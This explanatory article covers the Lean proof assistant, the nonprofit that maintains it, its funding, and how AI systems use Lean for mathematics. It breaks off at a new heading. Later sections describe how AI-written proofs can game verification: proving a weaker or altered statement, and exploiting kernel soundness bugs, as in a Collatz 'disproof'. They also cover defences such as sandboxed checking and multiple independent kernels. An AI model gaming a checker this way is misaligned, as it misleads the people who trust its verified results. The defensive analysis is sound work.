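# The Lean Focused Research Organization and formal verification as shared infrastructure for safe AI

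## What Lean is, and the nonprofit set up to maintain it

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it as code, and the computer checks each proof. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist, started Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. Mathematicians use it to check research, engineers use it to prove that software behaves as intended, and AI companies use it to check the mathematics their models produce. Since July 2023 a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), has developed the language. Its funding comes from foundations, the founder of a trading firm and, more recently, companies that depend on Lean.

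### From a written proof to a checked one

A theorem nobody doubts is enough to show the machinery:

```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. The word `by` introduces a list of instructions called tactics. The tactic `rfl` (for "reflexivity") proves a goal whose two sides are the same.

Lean processes this line in two stages. In the first, the elaborator converts Lean notation into kernel terms, as the Lean FRO describes it. It fills in what the user left out, such as the fact that "2" means a natural number, and runs the tactic. This produces a proof term, the complete formal object behind the short written proof. Here the term is essentially `Eq.refl 2`, which applies the rule "everything equals itself" to the number 2.

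In the second stage, the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks whether the finished proof is valid. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly in the sense that 5 has the type "integer" in programming, and a proof as a term of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking its type. The kernel works out that `Eq.refl 2` has the type `2 = 2`, which matches the statement, so it accepts the proof.

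`rfl` proves `2 + 2 = 4` because the left side computes to 4, but it fails with an error on `2 = 3`. Even if someone skipped the `rfl` tactic and gave the kernel `Eq.refl 2` as a proof of `2 = 3`, the kernel would compare the two types, compute that 2 and 3 are different numbers, and reject the term.

Serious proofs need far more help from automation. One example on the project's home page, Lean FRO's *Lean Programming Language*, amounts to showing that no whole numbers x and y put both 11x + 13y between 27 and 45 and 7x − 9y between −10 and 4. The user's entire proof is the word `grind`, a tactic that searches for a proof by combining several reasoning methods. The code behind `grind` is large and complicated, and it may well contain mistakes. Those mistakes can't make Lean accept a wrong proof, because `grind` must produce a proof term that the kernel checks from scratch. In a January 2026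 talk, *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2026) put the kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++ and said that everything else in the system only generates terms for it to check. One of the slides reads, "If the kernel has bugs, proofs mean nothing," since Lean relies on those lines alone to reject wrong proofs.

There is one word that a newcomer to Lean should know before trusting any file:

```lean
theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := by sorry
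```

Lean processes this without an error but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof of any statement, true or false, and it works by inserting an axiom that asserts the statement. The command `#print axioms two_eq_three` shows the axiom, and every later theorem that relies on `two_eq_three` also depends on that axiom.

This is useful for planning a long proof. Someone can state twenty intermediate lemmas, put `sorry` after each, confirm that the main theorem follows from them, and then fill in the missing proofs one at a time or give them to other people. But it also means that a file can compile without proving its theorem. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run some tests before drawing conclusions from AI-generated Lean code.

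The kernel also doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician on the Lean FRO's strategic advisory board, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest to a journal.

### Mathlib

People writing proofs in Lean rarely start from scratch. They build on Mathlib, the community's shared library of formalized mathematics, which supplies definitions and known results that new proofs cite much as a paper cites earlier papers. Volunteers started Mathlib in 2017. It passed 200,000 theorems in 2025 and has kept growing. Mathlib won the 2026 Prix Demailly, the Épijournal de Géométrie Algébrique's prize for open science in mathematics. The jury praised it as infrastructure that could permanently change mathematical practice.

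A workshop at the Simons Foundation in June 2025 shows how the library grows. Kontorovich had drawn up a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. A blueprint lists every statement in a proof and shows which ones depend on which. Software engineers had been volunteering at weekends to prove individual statements. During the workshop's second week, participants worked on the remaining statements for five eight-hour days, and Kontorovich completed the last step. The theorem was first proved more than a century ago, so the value of the work, as the Simons Foundation explains, was in producing lemmas that anyone can reuse.

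Mathlib's growth has made more work for the people who review contributions. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* reports a backlog of about 300 proposed changes, with a median wait of around two weeks. A computer can check that a contribution is correct, but an experienced person has to judge whether a definition is the right one to build on.

### How a research project became an organization

In 2015 Sebastian Ullrich, a master's student from Karlsruhe visiting Carnegie Mellon University, began contributing to Lean. For several years afterwards, he and de Moura were the only people adding code to Lean itself, but the number of users grew. In 2021 the community confirmed a difficult new proof at the request of the prominent mathematician Peter Scholze, and *Nature* covered the result. That autumn the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a center focused on Lean.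 According to the Simons Foundation, a week later the nonprofit incubator Convergent Research asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they would like to turn Lean into a new kind of nonprofit.

They had reason to say yes. "We were writing papers and our focus was the research," de Moura told the foundation about the earlier years. As the community grew, people came to expect a product, with good error messages, regular releases and documentation. Academic careers do not reward that work. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Convergent's founders, Marblestone and Gamick, write that investors and industry have little incentive to build research tools that everybody can use, and that universities seldom provide the engineering teams such tools need.

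Their remedy is the focused research organization, or FRO, a time-limited nonprofit with a full-time team that builds one piece of scientific infrastructure. When Marblestone and Gamick picked the first FROs, they looked for problems that 10 to 30 employees could solve in three to seven years with $20–50 million. They also urge each FRO to plan from the start for its end, when its tools may pass to a permanent foundation, the state or a company. The two founders, who advocate for their own model, count the spread of Lean among mathematicians as one of its successes. But Lean had users before the FRO existed, so it is fairer to judge the organization by what it has done for them since.

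The Lean FRO (2023) announced its launch on July 25, 2023, with de Moura and Ullrich as founders and a five-year mission. Under its first roadmap, Lean had to scale to larger projects, become easier to use, gain proper documentation, become self-sustaining, and automate more of the tedious parts of a proof. According to the roadmap, a proof in Lean was often more than twenty times as long as the same proof in prose.

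According to its own review, the Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year, merged 1,545 code changes, and introduced a package registry called Reservoir and a documentation tool called Verso. Monthly active users rose 49% and the number of university courses rose 89%. The team also acknowledged that some updates had made Mathlib slower, that it had responded too slowly to new users' problems, and that the reference manual was unfinished. It considered dropping the proof-length ratio as a metric because it had found no reliable way to calculate it.

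In 2025 the team replaced Lean's old C++ compiler with one written in Lean, halved the memory needed to open all of Mathlib, and released `grind`. By January 2026, `grind` appeared more than 2,800 times in Mathlib, according to de Moura. More than 90,000 people had installed Lean's editor extension since the start of 2024.

The Lean FRO had promised a release candidate of its standard library, an automatic code formatter, and a new notation for writing programs together with their proofs for the year to July 2026, but not all of this was finished on time. Its current roadmap, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, still lists the formatter and the notation as work to finish and describes the standard library as only nearing a stable state. The delays matter to anyone who builds on Lean because each significant change to the language or library can break existing proofs, and de Moura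 had told users in January that 2026 would be the last year of such changes.

The current roadmap covers six months, while earlier ones covered a year, because the team says the field is changing too quickly for longer commitments. AI is the reason for several of its choices. Error messages and documentation must now serve AI agents as well as people, and Lean will ship with a tool that lets agents operate it. Three in-house projects (Tau Ceti, Hex and Palomar) produce or register AI-written mathematics and software. New commands will let any user recheck a proof with an independently written kernel.

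Users keep asking for a debugger, the standard tool for stepping through a running program to find a fault. The Lean FRO has declined to build one for now, on the grounds that AI agents already isolate bugs well and that a debugger is "a capability that matters less every month". That is a defensible bet given how few compiler engineers the team has, but it goes against what users have asked for.

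### Who pays

The first funders were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the healthcare philanthropist Richard Merkin. The Simons gift was $5 million. The charity Founders Pledge joined them within the first year.

In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, split equally between the Lean FRO and a new, separate body called the Mathlib Initiative (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). The Lean FRO's share was for making Lean easier to use and bringing formal and ordinary mathematical writing closer together. The Mathlib Initiative, housed at Renaissance Philanthropy, pays professional reviewers to work on the backlog that volunteers could not clear. XTX also finances Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund, which grew to $31.5 million in March 2026. That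 fund makes grants to outside projects, many of them built on Lean, so its total should not be counted as income for the Lean FRO.

Corporate money came later. Harmonic, a startup whose AI system Aristotle relies on Lean to verify its answers, announced its gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, which the Lean FRO dates to February 2026. In July 2026, Amazon promised what it called substantial, long-term support, the largest single donation in the organization's history. Amazon gave no sum in the announcement, which appears in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, but it must be more than $5 million, the size of both the Simons gift and Gerko's gift to the Lean FRO.

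Publicly known funding totals $10.3 million without Amazon's contribution and something over $15 million with it, not counting Sloan, Merkin and the other donors. That is less than the $20–50 million Convergent had in mind for a typical FRO. The money supports a staff of about twenty, going by the team list in *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025).

### Is Lean a public good?

Economists call something a public good if nobody can easily be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the usual example. The Lean software also qualifies, because anyone may download it, read its code and change it without reducing what is available to anyone else. Unlike users of street lighting, Lean users can also improve what they share by adding lemmas to Mathlib, which makes the next user's work easier.

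Lean can be copied for free, but the people who work on it have limited time. While a reviewer spends an hour on one contribution, the other 299 in the queue wait, and a compiler engineer who is working on tools for AI agents can't write a debugger at the same time. Their work is the expensive part of Lean, and it is what the donations pay for.

A good like this invites free-riding, which means using it and letting others pay for it. An AI company can reason that Lean will be there next year whether or not the company contributes, and that a donation would help its competitors as much as itself. Lean's funding fits this theory fairly well. De Moura counts Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Lean's industrial users, and Anthropic published Lean formalizations of its new results in August 2026 and announced one of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. None of these five companies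 was among the sponsors listed on the Lean FRO's home page in October 2026, which were Gerko, Convergent, the three original funders, Harmonic, Amazon and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Pramaana Labs, a startup, launched in June 2026 with $27 million from Khosla Ventures for Lean-based verification, more than five times Gerko's gift to the Lean FRO.

The charge is somewhat too strong. Microsoft employed de Moura when Lean began. Google DeepMind backs CSLib, a library that does for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, and maintains a public collection of open conjectures stated in Lean. These contributions are valuable, but they go to what the contributor wants built and seldom to the release process or the error messages.

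Some firms do pay. According to Computer Weekly, Amazon says people find it easier to trust a proof when they can inspect the tools behind it. A company that sells proofs of correctness needs customers, auditors and regulators to believe them, and if its checker were secret, they would have to take the company's word that the proofs were sound. Openness is therefore part of what such a company sells, so a large enough user can gain by paying even if its rivals pay nothing.

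But it leaves Lean dependent on a handful of donors. Gerko's money is committed to a three-year program on usability, so it can't be used for anything else, and it will run out at about the time the five-year mission ends. Amazon is the largest donor and also employs de Moura, Lean's chief architect, as a senior principal applied scientist at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. De Moura therefore sets Lean's priorities while working for the customer that stands to gain the most from them.

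There is no obvious sign that the gift has skewed the roadmap. Software verification, the field Amazon cares about most, takes up much of the current plan, but it was already prominent in the 2025–26 plan, which predates the gift. That timing is limited evidence, since Amazon had employed de Moura for some time by then. Tools for mathematicians and teachers come first in the current plan. As formal checks, the Lean FRO has a board of directors and an advisory board, and Convergent sits on the boards of its FROs.

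The last safeguard is the license, which lets a dissatisfied community copy the code and carry on without the organization. In practice that would be hard, because few people outside the team know the elaborator well enough to take it over, and the Lean FRO warns that work on it is unsuitable for newcomers. Lean's dependence on a small group of experts may be a bigger risk than its dependence on any one donor.

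The five years end in the summer of 2028. According to the Simons Foundation, the Lean FRO will then disband and become a nonprofit foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. Both collect dues from corporate members, many of them competitors, which is one well-tried way to get companies that would otherwise benefit for free to pay. The plan dates from the first roadmap, but the Lean FRO has not set out in its roadmaps who would join, what they would pay, or how votes would be shared between a company like Amazon and the volunteers who built Mathlib. The current roadmap has no item on the transition, and when it expires in February 2027, about a year and a half will remain before the five years end.

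## How AI systems use Lean to do mathematics

Language models can write convincing proofs of almost anything, including false statements. Google DeepMind encountered this when it had a model attempt the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". To find those 13, a mathematician has to check all 200. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can do most of this checking.

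### Propose, check, revise

The model writes a proof, Lean returns errors or unfinished goals, and the model tries again. Here is a small theorem, that squaring two natural numbers keeps them in order:

```lean
theorem square_le (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a * a ≤ b * b := by
  apply Nat.mul_le_mul
  · exact h
  · exact h
```

A model might first try `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. This fails because `omega` can't handle products of variables, and Lean returns an error listing the constraints that `omega` could not rule out. Next the model tries `apply Nat.mul_le_mul`, which uses a library lemma for multiplying two inequalities together. Lean accepts this step but reports two open goals, both `a ≤ b`. This is the assumption `h`, so the model adds `exact h` twice. No goals remain, and the kernel checks the finished proof term to determine whether the proof is accepted.

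Users don't have to trust the model's search any more than they have to trust `grind`. If the model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, Lean reports an unknown name, and the model has to find a real lemma.

An AI system can pass Lean's check with less work by replacing the theorem with an easier one. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, works on files that mark which parts the model may edit. According to *h1* (2026), which compares a newer prover with Nexus, some of these parts hold proof code, and others hold values that the model must supply, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. The rest of the statement stays fixed.

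In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 353 open Erdős problems. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. They also tested a simpler agent that only alternated between writing Lean and checking it. It solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

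A failed check in Lean is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the proof may be wrong or may be correct but take too long to check. On Erdős problem 125, every attempt by the *h1* prover ran into Lean's time limits.

### Lean's verdict as a training reward

Developers can also use Lean's verdicts to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If the proofs are in English, either a human has to grade them, which is slow and expensive, or a second model does, and it may give high marks to a well-written but incorrect proof. Lean checks proofs automatically, for as many attempts as the developer can run. It can also locate the first step that fails, so training can reward the sound steps before it.

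Practice problems are also easy to get. A developer can have a model translate problems into Lean in bulk, without knowing the solutions, and then have the system attempt them. Asher (2025), writing in the Lean community's online forum, compared this method with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. A bad translation does little harm during practice, because the system can still practice on the mistranslated problem and Lean still checks the answer correctly. Translation errors matter much more when someone announces the proof as a new result.

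In July 2024, AlphaProof, the predecessor of Nexus, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's main mathematics contest for school students. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls it the pioneering agent of its kind. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), every AI system that has reached a medal standard at the Olympiad with formal proofs has used Lean.

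Other systems overtook AlphaProof within a year. Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to Lean FRO's *About*, the startup Axiom's prover solved eight of the twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, during the competition. It later solved all twelve. Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system with no specially trained prover, also solved all twelve. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes the system as a general coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, with a set of Lean tools. This design lets users switch to a better model without any training.

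The largest results of 2026 also came from general models. These models write Lean much as they write other code, and contest problems are no longer a good measure of their ability.

### From ten results to 722 papers

Nexus searches for proofs in Lean from the start. OpenAI's model instead found the arguments for ten new results, which OpenAI published in August 2026, and helped people write them up before translating each argument into Lean, a step known as autoformalization. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

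Translating a proof into Lean can be a bigger job than finding it. Another OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes most of the difference to one deep theorem that the proof relied on and nobody had yet formalized.

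In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who runs the Xena blog, started a community project in 2024 to formalize a proof in Lean and expected it to take years. Anthropic counts 13 million lines of Lean in its formalization, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

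In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes as a unified tree of mathematical statements. An agent could look at the tree to see which theorems still needed proofs and what depended on them, so it no longer had to remember the whole project. Prove2Me also kept a description of each theorem in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse each other's work. People gave only occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

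Buzzard recounts on Xena that compiling the proof exhausted the memory of an ordinary machine, and that it compiled after Anthropic provided access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical write-up that most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib.

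Buzzard thinks the achievement shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Formalization is also getting faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November 9, Anthropic could repeat the job in 30 hours.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was broader. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it contained 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given to an internal model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In one result with a Lean proof, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part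 above 7/8.

Buzzard counted around 45% of the papers as coming with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and Quanta Magazine put it at about a third. OpenAI said it would add formalizations as it obtained them, so some of the difference may come from when each count was made.

The papers with Lean code seem more reliable. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had been formalized. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the warning in the repository's description that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

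### Tau Ceti, Hex and Palomar

AI companies choose their own targets, and code written to prove one famous theorem is often hard to reuse for the next. Through its three AI projects, the Lean FRO is trying to get more lasting value out of AI-written Lean.

Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is a library in which AI agents write all the mathematics, including the definitions and proofs. People write the roadmaps, which set out what to formalize. Other AI agents review each contribution against rubrics that people maintain, which include checks for mistranslations and for vacuous statements, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions. For example, "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is vacuous because no even prime is greater than 2.

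Tau Ceti's documentation calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". The project plans to build trust in them by proving further theorems that use them, since a wrong definition should eventually lead to a result that is plainly wrong or impossible to prove. Mathematicians come to trust ordinary definitions in much the same way. But this takes time, and the newest definitions are always the least tested. The project is also short of money. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the project hopes that its larger contributors will eventually cover the cost of reviewing too.

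Hex, a family of libraries for exact computation in algebra, applies a similar division of labor to software. Examples include programs that find the determinant of a matrix or a short vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points). People write the specification, the formal statement of what each program must do, and AI agents write the program and the proof that it meets the specification. The Lean FRO considers the results competitive with the best unverified software.

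Palomar, which opened for submissions in August 2026, is a public registry of checked results. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that such a registry is needed because a reader who wants to rely on someone's Lean code has to confirm that the proofs compile, that they use no extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal description. The first two checks are mechanical. To make the third manageable, Palomar's template puts the statement in a short file called `Challenge.lean`, which people read, and keeps the proof elsewhere, however long it is. The registry publishes the exact statement along with the reviewers' comments.

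### When the proof is right and the claim is not

Palomar's third check is the one that Lean can't do. Buzzard illustrates the problem with a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and, in slightly different notation, reads as follows:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the two sides are equal, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition because a false statement can be well-formed.

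People would soon notice this slip, since nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version covered only positive numbers but also required a and b to be equal. The equation would become 2aⁿ = cⁿ, which would make the nth root of 2 a fraction, and that is easy to disprove. An AI system could quickly prove this version, the kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the file could still have Fermat's name on it.

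A mathematician who knows Lean can spot such errors in a two-line statement. The zeta function theorem is also short, at nine lines that use Mathlib's definition. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in November 2026, is a harder case. The original proof was spread over tens of thousands of pages, and Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing it. About 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti determine what the final theorem means. Many describe the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general family, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence for them was that the proof went through. That is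 strong evidence, because a badly wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and so unprovable, but it doesn't rule out an error that leaves the theorem true.

In the October release, the Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper does. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished. A reader would therefore be wrong to assume that Lean has checked a paper's main theorem just because the paper comes with Lean code. Buzzard had no reason to expect the same problem in the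 other papers, but as of mid-November nobody had systematically compared all the Lean statements with the papers.

Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) start with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The proof they gave it is still wrong.

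This happens because the loop stops as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the statement, without checking whether the model followed the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up in finite time under an outside force, and Lean confirms the theorem. But one lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, and the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each wave k in a two-dimensional grid. The paper uses terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for a finite total. The Lean proof uses a fourth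 power, which requires one more derivative. The paper and the Lean code also bound the effect of pressure with different formulas, derived by different arguments.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. The function in the lemma is smooth, so an extra derivative is always available, and the kernel accepted the complete proof with the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper's version is wrong. But if a mathematician wants to use the paper's sharper estimate in new work, a human referee still has to check it because Lean has not.

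They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no algorithm can always solve. That rules out a translator guaranteed to be faithful on every possible text. A specialist can still compare one paper with one formalization, as they did, though they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

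In physics, the assumptions must also fit the real system. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, prove in Lean that kinetic energy is never negative for a particle described only by a positive mass and a velocity in one dimension. The proof is correct and the formal statement matches what they intended. But a physicist has to judge from evidence outside Lean whether this description of the particle is good enough for a particular experiment.

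## Whether Lean's verdict can be trusted when an AI wrote the proof

Lean might accept a wrong proof even when the formal statement means what its author intended. An error that allows this is called a soundness bug, and people working with AI models found several in Lean's kernel between July and September 2026.

A single soundness bug can be enough to prove anything. Lean has a statement called `False`, which has no valid proof, and the following theorem about it is correct:

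```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Any statement follows from a proof of `False`. So if someone gets the kernel to accept such a proof, the same file can then "prove" both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

### More than one checker

Lean's main protection is that nobody has to rely on a single kernel. A proof term is a complete object, so Lean can export it to a file, and a program written by someone else can check it without running any of Lean. Chris Bailey wrote the main external checker, nanoda, in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on that checker, explains that a good test suite is no substitute for a second checker because soundness bugs are rare and usually sit in places the developer never thought to test. A second programmer may think of a case that the first one missed. In June 2026,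 a few weeks before the first of the summer's bugs, Lean FRO (2026) argued in slides that disagreement between kernels exposes errors that neither would catch alone.

Anyone can write a checker and submit it to a public test, the Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena*. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, because accepting one is the dangerous mistake, and only later by speed. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof, while the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97.

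How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. In the Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof*, an honest proof is one whose author wants it to be valid, and a malicious one is built to mislead. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious. For those the manual recommends Comparator, which starts from two files. Someone trustworthy writes the challenge, with `sorry` where the proof should go:

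```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry
```

The AI system supplies the solution, which contains the same theorem with a proof. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. It then exports the proof terms as plain data, and none of the AI's code runs after that. Outside the sandbox, Comparator validates the exported file and has the kernel check the proofs. If the user adds the option `--paranoid`, several kernels check them. Comparator also confirms that the proofs use only permitted axioms and that the theorem matches the challenge, including every definition it depends on. Without that comparison, a solution could change the meaning of `+` while leaving the text of the theorem unchanged.

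### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing had found no exception. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, which was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

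De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated errors. The one in the official kernel concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type defined by listing the ways to build its members, and it is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition. A tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees is an example:

```lean
inductive Tree where
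  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type, and it dropped any arguments that type didn't use before checking them. Nanoda checked those arguments, but it failed to verify a name in expressions that extract a field from a structure. The false proof put one of these expressions, which the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in an argument that the official kernel never checked.

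On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. An hour later, the Lean FRO pushed a fix that makes the kernel check the missing arguments. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes to that day's release, warned that Comparator alone might not catch the bug. The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default.

A week before the kernel bug came to light, nanoda's own error had been found and Bailey's project had a fix for it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested that both errors surfaced together because models had recently become good enough to find them. More discoveries followed, as one would expect if Breitner is right.

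Patrick Hulin had already used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find a different kernel bug. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that Comparator users were safe from it. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, according to de Moura. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from these weeks. Only two fixed soundness bugs that could get past Comparator when it ran without an external checker, and one of those was the Collatz bug.

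Nanoda's record ended in August, when Selsam reported three more routes to a proof of `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean FRO released the fixes in *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) on August 21, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later.

| Error | Repair | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel stored the results of comparisons in a way that let earlier questions change later answers | Store each result only for the exact pair compared | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
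| When the kernel could not tell whether a term was a proposition, it treated the answer as "no" | Reject the term | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; the Lean FRO believes lean4lean does not have the error |
| A counter used in managing memory could overflow and corrupt data | Freeze the counter at its limit | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected |

These were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic, and the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three August bugs needed deliberately constructed input. They therefore posed little risk to a mathematician who writes and checks their own proofs. The risk is greater for someone who receives a million lines from an AI system, because nobody has read those lines to see whether they were constructed to exploit such a bug.

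### How much a second checker adds

Suppose a false proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the official kernel and the same chance of getting past nanoda. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If the two fail independently, the chance that both accept it is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third independent checker would make it one in a billion. But the general rule is

P(both accept) = P(kernel accepts) × P(nanoda accepts, given that the kernel accepts),

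and the last factor is 1/1,000 only if the kernel's failure tells us nothing about nanoda's. Lean4lean shows how badly this can go wrong. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug as well. For that bug the last factor was close to 1, and running lean4lean as a second checker would have added almost nothing.

Separately written code can share mistakes too. Nanoda was written independently in a different language, yet it accepted the false proof in the table's second row. If nanoda also accepts one in ten of the false proofs that the kernel accepts, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their failures were independent.

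The 1 in 1,000 figure applies to a proof that goes wrong by accident. An AI system deliberately searching for errors in the checkers can keep trying until something works, so the risk depends on whether each checker contains any usable error at all. Suppose the chance of that is 30% per checker. The chance that all of them are vulnerable is then 9% with two independent checkers and about 0.24%, or 1 in 400, with five. Adding checkers still helps a great deal, but the starting risk is much higher. For an out-of-date checker with a published bug, the chance is 100%, which is why the Lean FRO now tracks nanoda's updates daily.

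The searcher also has to fit all the errors into one proof. This is harder than finding them separately, though the Collatz file combined two.

### Paulson's objection

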